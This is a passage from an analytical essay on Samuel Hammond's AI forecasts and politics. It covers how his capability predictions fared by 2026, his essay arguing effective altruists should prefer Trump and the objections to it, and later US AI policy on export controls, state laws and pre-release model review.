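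Neither proposal is a reply to Hammond, but both show that his threshold leaves open what officials should do once they learn which companies are training the largest models. They could test those models, license them or shut the training down. Hammond argues that licensing would fix today's definitions in law just when they are most likely to go out of date. He answers calls for a pause by arguing that technology advances along branching paths, so survival depends more on which path people choose than on how fast they go, though he accepts that speed can leave too little time to change course. Mowshowitz agreed that the path matters more, but pointed out that people also need time to discover which paths exist. That is close to the case for a pause, and Hammond concedes part of it with his exception for speed.

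Hammond has continued to discuss the question with people on several sides. The Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a six-month pause, interviewed him about the theses for more than two hours in *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating*. The podcaster Razib Khan also built an episode, *Sam Hammond*, around them. In The Blaze's *The third way navigating AI's knife edge*, Hammond argued for a middle path between expecting utopia and expecting apocalypse.

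In 2026 Hammond joined a FORUM panel in Washington on whether society should slow AI for safety or accelerate to keep its economic and geopolitical lead. Drayson gives the panel's subject in *Updates from the AI Team* but not the arguments or the other speakers. Drayson also reports that Hammond's FAI colleague Blaine Dillingham opposed a pause at a debate in Chicago.

### How the forecasts have fared

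Sceptics of Hammond's timetable may doubt that AI capabilities advance fast, that their effects spread fast, or that institutions will break as a result. So far, his timetable has held up best on capabilities.

In 2023 Hammond cited forecasts of a weak form of AGI by 2026 and of AI that could pass for human on most tasks by 2029. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI, by which he meant as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He excluded physical work and dealing with other people, and still found important tasks on which the model fell well short. The 2026 forecast looks about right, and AI may reach the 2029 milestone early.

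Hammond wrote in the theses, at a time in 2024 when many people thought AI was reaching a plateau, that the previous twelve months of progress were the slowest there would be for the foreseeable future. Mowshowitz put the chance of this holding for the next five years at about 85 per cent. The best check on the claim so far is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared eighteen months of results with forecasts by himself, AI researchers, company leaders and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. He found that progress had kept to a faster trend that began in 2024, and that nearly everyone except the company leaders had underestimated it.

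| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
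| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% by the end of 2025 |

Hammond was also right about the source of the improvement. A language model learns by predicting the next word of human writing, and he argued that better prediction alone would level off at roughly human ability. To go further, labs would need methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. He expected such methods to benefit from greater scale as soon as they worked. Mowshowitz put the probability of this at about 75 per cent. He was unsure whether prediction alone would level off near human ability, because predicting everything that people write might require at least the ability of the cleverest writer.

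Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so Hammond's argument implies that progress should be especially rapid in mathematics and programming, as it has been. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven in September 2026, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. But the labs combined reinforcement learning with ever larger language models, so their success does not show whether prediction alone would have stalled.

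AI models have improved less at work that is hard to check. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning a research project, and graded the results as it would an employee's. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met that standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

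In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported an average score of 65 per cent for the previous leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and explained why benchmarks can mislead. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, many compare a model with earlier models rather than with people, and companies sometimes train for the test. One small organisation's work is a narrow sample, but it supports the sceptics' point that a model can lead the rankings and still fall short of the person whose job Hammond expected it to take over after watching them for an hour or two.

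### Whether organisations set the pace

The fullest case for slow effects comes from researchers who also think AI will transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations change more slowly and that this will limit how fast AI affects society. Their argument builds on Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

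Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but each drug must still go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask which parts of the testing could safely go faster, instead of ignoring the delay or treating it as permanent. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This gap matters for how soon AI could automate AI research, the step that would most shorten Hammond's timetable.

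Hammond, by contrast, told the Center for Humane Technology that AGI was quite near and that the institutional changes it brings would probably be "much more compressed in time" than earlier ones. The figures so far partly support both sides. AI revenue and use at work have grown faster than forecasters expected, but Todd finds no large effect yet on economic output or employment, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. Even revenue of $100 billion a year is only about 0.3 per cent of the American economy.

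The overload Hammond predicts requires only individuals with chatbots and a court that cannot keep up, so slow organisations do not refute his theory. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is a stronger objection to his forecast that private bodies will take over the state's work, since those bodies would have to build organisations that people trust.

The two sides are also closer on policy than on forecasting. Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, much as Hammond blames old laws for holding back useful AI. They want serious institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Hammond likewise tells policymakers to start "bracing for impact". But Kapoor and colleagues see existing institutions as a source of stability worth repairing, whereas Hammond expects their replacements to have little in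 common with liberal democracy.

Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a new research organisation, not answering Hammond. Tyler Cowen did respond to the theses, but very briefly. According to Mowshowitz, he found them interesting but did not share the view. Hammond had cited Cowen in support of the thesis that free markets and big government grew up together as a package. It is unclear from Cowen's remark whether he doubted the speed of AI, its effects or the collapse of institutions.

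The claim that institutions will break remains largely untested. Mowshowitz strongly endorsed Hammond's thesis that human-level AI agents, if they spread rapidly, could destabilise most American institutions. None of the forecasts Todd scored measures this. The courts and tax offices still operate in 2026, but that doesn't refute Hammond, because his 2023 scenario had them failing only between 2032 and 2035. Better evidence would be the number of claims filed per judge, the time courts take to decide them and the share of tax returns that officials audit.

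## "The EA Case for Trump 2024" and the growth of conservative concern about AI

Later in 2024, Hammond argued in "The EA Case for Trump 2024" that Donald Trump would make a better president than Kamala Harris by the standards of effective altruists, most of whom are Democrats. He isn't an effective altruist himself. He thinks utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total welfare they produce, is incomplete as a personal morality but often the right tool for public policy. He asked readers to imagine casting the deciding vote and to ignore what their friends thought of Trump.

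Most of the essay is about drug prices, housing, taxes, immigration and birth rates. AI comes last, but Hammond thought it could easily outweigh the rest, because the next president might be in office when AGI arrived.

### Why Hammond trusted Republicans with AGI

Hammond relied on *Asymmetric Politics*, in which the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. The dangers of AGI are still mostly theoretical, so they have no constituency of their own. Hammond expected Democrats to reframe the subject around issues their existing groups cared about, such as discrimination, and to let those groups block the reforms AI would require. "Would you entrust the future of humanity to Randi Weingarten?" he asked, referring to the head of a large teachers' union.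 He thought Republicans could act on an idea alone if someone showed them that it fit conservative principles.

Hammond cites Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, as his precedent. In September 2019 the president's economic advisers concluded that making vaccines faster would prevent more infections than making them more effective. Trump signed an order on influenza vaccines that month, and Hammond traces Warp Speed to it. No lobby had asked for any of this. Hammond cites an estimate that the programme saved 140,000 American lives. The case shows that ideas prepared in advance can matter in an emergency. But Warp Speed began after the pandemic had arrived, so it is weaker evidence that Republicans would spend heavily on a danger nobody had yet seen.

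Hammond also found worries about AI across the right. Libertarians feared surveillance and censorship, populists feared that AI would undermine what it means to be human, and some evangelicals connected it with the end times. He admitted that the typical Republican lawmaker was much more optimistic, but warned that the party's hostility to Big Tech "could trigger a backlash at any moment".

Hammond also drew on his experience on an AI policy committee of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump term, and reported that its members took AGI and its risks seriously. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?* (2024), an interview with the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, he said that he had been an unpaid outside participant who submitted memos, and that the number of AI safety people on the committees had surprised him. Readers could not check this account, and Trump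 was publicly distancing himself from Project 2025 at the time. The account was evidence about people who hoped to staff the administration, but it revealed little about Trump himself.

### The objections to Trump himself

Commenters on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, complained that the essay left out much of what effective altruists care about. One noted that it did not discuss factory farming or PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV abroad, whose funding Trump had reduced. This commenter considered housing and tax policy negligible beside such causes, and argued that a president's character matters most in a crisis, when his party is a poor guide to what he will do. Another thought that Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election outweighed everything in the essay.

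Hunter Wieman, an economics doctoral student at Princeton, said "The EA Case for Trump 2024" read more like a case for Mitt Romney or a generic Republican, and that Trump was noticeably worse than either, starting with trade. This criticism also applies to the argument about AI, since Grossmann and Hopkins describe how the parties behave, and Trump often departs from how his party behaves.

Harris's record gave some support to Hammond's prediction of how Democrats would treat AI. In London in 2023, she asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly patient to lose health cover because of a faulty algorithm. One commenter suggested that she may simply have found it easier to win support for regulation by talking about existing harms.

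Labenz agreed with Hammond about nuclear power, skilled immigration and the need to build more, but still planned to vote for Harris. He thought Trump might prevent small conflicts while creating the conditions for a very large one. Hammond replied that Trump's unpredictability was an advantage, because people who think AI will end badly by default should want a president who might change the default.

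Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose a government must score 60 out of 100 to bring the country safely through the arrival of AGI. A steady administration always scores 50, and an erratic one is equally likely to score 20 or 70. The erratic one has the lower average, 45, but it succeeds half the time, while the steady one never does. If a score of 40 is enough, the steady administration always succeeds, while the erratic one still fails half the time.

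The argument depends on how bad the default is. Hammond cited the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe, as a hint that the default path leads to ruin. This is weak evidence, since the paradox has many other possible explanations. Labenz put the chance of catastrophe between 5 and 95 per cent, but believed that stable leadership could bring it towards the lower end. He noted that the AI models of 2024 understood human ethics better than most safety researchers had expected five or ten years earlier.

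Labenz was also wary of any ideological approach to AI, because he thought people had to study the technology on its own terms and change their minds as evidence came in. Hammond said that by "ideology" he meant only a willingness to act on ideas. He thought Labenz had a caricatured view of congressional Republicans. Hammond had joined reading groups with them on subjects people might not expect, such as Joan Robinson's work on employers' power over wages.

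Before Harris replaced Joe Biden as the candidate, Mowshowitz judged Biden better on AI in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, because Biden had issued the 2023 executive order and Trump had promised to repeal it. He granted that someone who thought disaster was nearly certain could argue for Trump as the high-variance choice.

### The race with China

Hammond's other reason for preferring Trump was China. He wrote that if the first country to reach AGI had even a modest chance of gaining a decisive economic and military advantage, that country had to be the United States. One EA Forum commenter replied that building a doomsday machine before the enemy does is a strategy with a poor record. The commenter feared that effective altruists had already done harm by spreading the idea among AI companies, and would do more by spreading it to governments.

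Labenz argued at greater length against a race. He thought neither country could win permanent dominance and that the likely result was a standoff like the nuclear one. He did not want to add a second danger of that kind. Few people, he said, would put the annual risk of catastrophic nuclear war below 0.1 per cent, and it might be 0.5 per cent or more. Over a century, those rates amount to risks of about 10 and 39 per cent.

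Hammond answered that he did not imagine a superintelligence imposing American rule on the world. He expected that the first country to automate its research and factories would grow much richer, and he wanted the United States to spend some of that wealth on defending itself. He also argued that Biden had in some ways been more aggressive towards China than Trump, for example by restricting exports of advanced AI chips.

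Hammond supports those restrictions, but he told Labenz that he would probably oppose them if AGI were far off, because they raised tensions and were easy to evade. He thought AGI was close, and that an extra year or two of American lead might therefore be decisive. Even if China stole a finished model, it would lack the chips to run it on a large scale.

Labenz asked why the United States should deny China a productivity boom if that was all it wanted for itself. He expected China to make its own chips eventually, and worried that isolation would push its researchers towards a more dangerous kind of AI. He drew on Hammond's own argument that people had been too quick to dismiss the threat from systems built on reinforcement learning. Hammond argued that control of chips and cloud computing lets Washington set standards for AI elsewhere. But that leverage lasts only while other countries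 need American hardware, and the restrictions give China a strong reason to replace it.

Hammond has kept to this position. In 2026 he and his colleague Daniel King published a commentary calling the MATCH Act, a bill, "the missing piece" in American export controls on AI, as Drayson records. His team is also open to talks with Beijing. In October 2026 its newsletter, Policy Gradients, ran a piece that welcomed a US-China hotline on AI as a great step forward.

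### How the case fared once Trump took office

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of his inauguration, as AEI's *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) recounts. Hammond had told Labenz that he expected Trump to replace it on the first day with an order that kept the monitoring of very large models. In 2023, Hammond had written that he was "pleasantly surprised" to find a compute threshold in Biden's order, a remark Mowshowitz collected in *Reactions to the Executive Order*. Trump's order came three days after the repeal and effectively ended the requirement for safety tests. The new policy did not reflect the committee members' interest in AGI.

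An EA Forum post, *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* (2025), compared Hammond's essay with two others. It called his arguments not very specific, but credited him with getting the focus on China he wanted. Hammond had linked to a poll in which 69 per cent of voters, including 64 per cent of Republicans, supported Biden's order, as evidence that AI safety did not divide the parties. Trump repealed the order anyway. The post also concluded that writers who reasoned from the Republican Party's usual behaviour had underestimated how much depended on Trump personally, which was similar to Wieman's earlier objection.

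Hammond replied that "we've been mostly sampling from the left tail", meaning the bad end of the range of possible outcomes, but that his official position was still "too soon to tell". By then Richard Hanania, who had made one of the other two cases, was calling his vote a mistake. Hammond's answer is consistent with his argument for taking a gamble, since a few bad early results do not prove that a bet was unwise. But he did not say what results would prove it unwise, which makes his case for Trump hard to test.

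The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was better received. Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, called it "a far better plan than I expected", but worried about its demand for unbiased models and its hostility to state regulation. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* found it encouraging compared with what many had feared. Both judged the plan against low expectations, and neither shows that Hammond shaped it.

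Around the same time, the administration reversed itself and allowed Nvidia to sell the H20, an AI chip, to China. Transformer quoted Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, who criticised the decision for putting American dominance at risk for the sake of "one chipmaker's near-term profits". The decision was awkward for Hammond because it loosened controls that he thought might be decisive. If Buchanan was right about the motive, a Republican administration had also favoured a commercial interest over a national strategy, as Hammond had expected Democrats to do.

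### How Hammond reaches conservatives

Hammond can reach conservatives more directly than through his essays, because the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) runs a part-time AI fellowship for conservative policy professionals in Washington. FAI held a party for the first cohort in July 2025, after a six-week course. The third cohort's course lasted eight weeks, from 29 May to 24 July 2026, and had 20 fellows and more than ten speakers, according to FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*. It asked fellows, among other questions, what a conservative vision for AI policy looks like. Drayson reports that these fellows worked in think tanks, government, industry and academia. For the next cohort, due in winter 2027, the program will be called the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*.

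Even if every cohort had been that size, the programme would have trained only 60 people by the summer of 2026. Sixty people in the right Washington offices could matter a good deal, but showing that they did would require evidence of what they later wrote or advised. A colleague, Wrena Sproat, leads the programme day to day.

Hammond also mentors researchers at MATS, the AI safety training programme, where mentors meet each participant for one or two hours a week. Projects in MATS's *FAI AI Team* include designs for outside auditing of AI companies and "center-right AI talent development and rapid placement". The second project openly aims to place people who understand AI in conservative institutions. It also connects the AI safety field with conservative organisations, which seldom recruit from each other.

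Hammond testified to a House subcommittee in 2023 and told Labenz that he worked with congressional offices of both parties every day. The best-documented results are King's. In its report on the 2027 labour budget, a House committee adopted King's recommendation to train more workers to build data centres. King also gave technical help on a bill against the theft of American AI models, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced unanimously. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte proposed $100 million for the government's AI testing centre in a draft AI bill, in line with another of King's recommendations. Drayson, the source for these results, works for FAI, so this is the team's own account. It shows that Hammond's team can affect legislation, mostly on practical matters unrelated to the collapse of institutions.

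### The revolt over state AI laws

Conservative concern about AI became a political force in the dispute over whether Washington should stop states from regulating it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose question about music royalties Hammond had remembered, led the effort. She wanted to preserve state protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can imitate, and these ordinary political concerns were enough to defeat the moratorium without arguments about AGI.

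The administration kept trying, and threatened to sue states that regulated AI, as The Week's *AI* reported. Platformer's 2026 column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials also pressed Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills that would have required AI companies to meet safety and transparency rules. The column argued that public anger over data centres was setting the administration against its own voters and making a national ban even less likely.

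In November 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, by Daniel Castro, described a possible alliance of populist Republicans and progressive Democrats to slow AI and curb the big technology companies. Castro preferred a coalition of pragmatists from both parties who would speed up AI adoption. Hammond would fit awkwardly into either coalition, since he wants strict oversight of the leading labs and much less regulation of nearly everyone else.

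Hammond had predicted a Republican backlash, but there is no evidence that he caused it. His stated views also don't clearly put him on either side of this dispute. The "Ninety-five Theses" call for states to leave AI safety alone and for federal oversight of the frontier labs. A ban on state laws with no federal law to replace them would have given him the first without the second, and it is unclear from the theses whether he would accept that.

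### From the Paris speech to "Super Intelligence"

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Less than a year later the centre was preparing to examine new models before their release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it early access.

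Platformer attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. David Sacks, who had led the administration's attacks on "doomers", had also recently left his post as its AI adviser. Officials could draw on Biden's order and a review process that Britain was developing. Platformer's account does not mention Hammond, and Mythos's hacking ability is enough to explain why the government acted when it did.

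The resulting executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. One clause states that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing". But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order also sets up a government benchmark for detecting when a model has become dangerous. It considers this a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order provided. Platformer reported that, while officials were still planning the reviews, some critics worried that the administration would use any licensing regime to block models it considered "woke".

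This is close to the testing and disclosure Hammond had asked for, and it revives something like the monitoring he had expected Trump to keep. But the way it came about counts against his essay, which argued that Republicans were the better party for AGI because they could act on a danger while it was still theoretical. The administration dismissed the danger until a model demonstrated it, and then acted within months.

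The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Hammond renamed his own programme at FAI five weeks later, on 2 November, so in this case the White House made the first documented change. He gave his own reasons, chiefly that AI agents can now work in large teams for weeks and make discoveries of their own.

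Hammond only partly accepted the president's usage. He wants to reserve "Super Intelligence" for frontier systems and keep "AI" as the wider term that also covers chess engines and spam filters. He advised this and future administrations to do the same "if only for the sake of conceptual clarity". In the same announcement, he released a browser extension that does not make this distinction and changes "AI" to "SI" everywhere on the internet.
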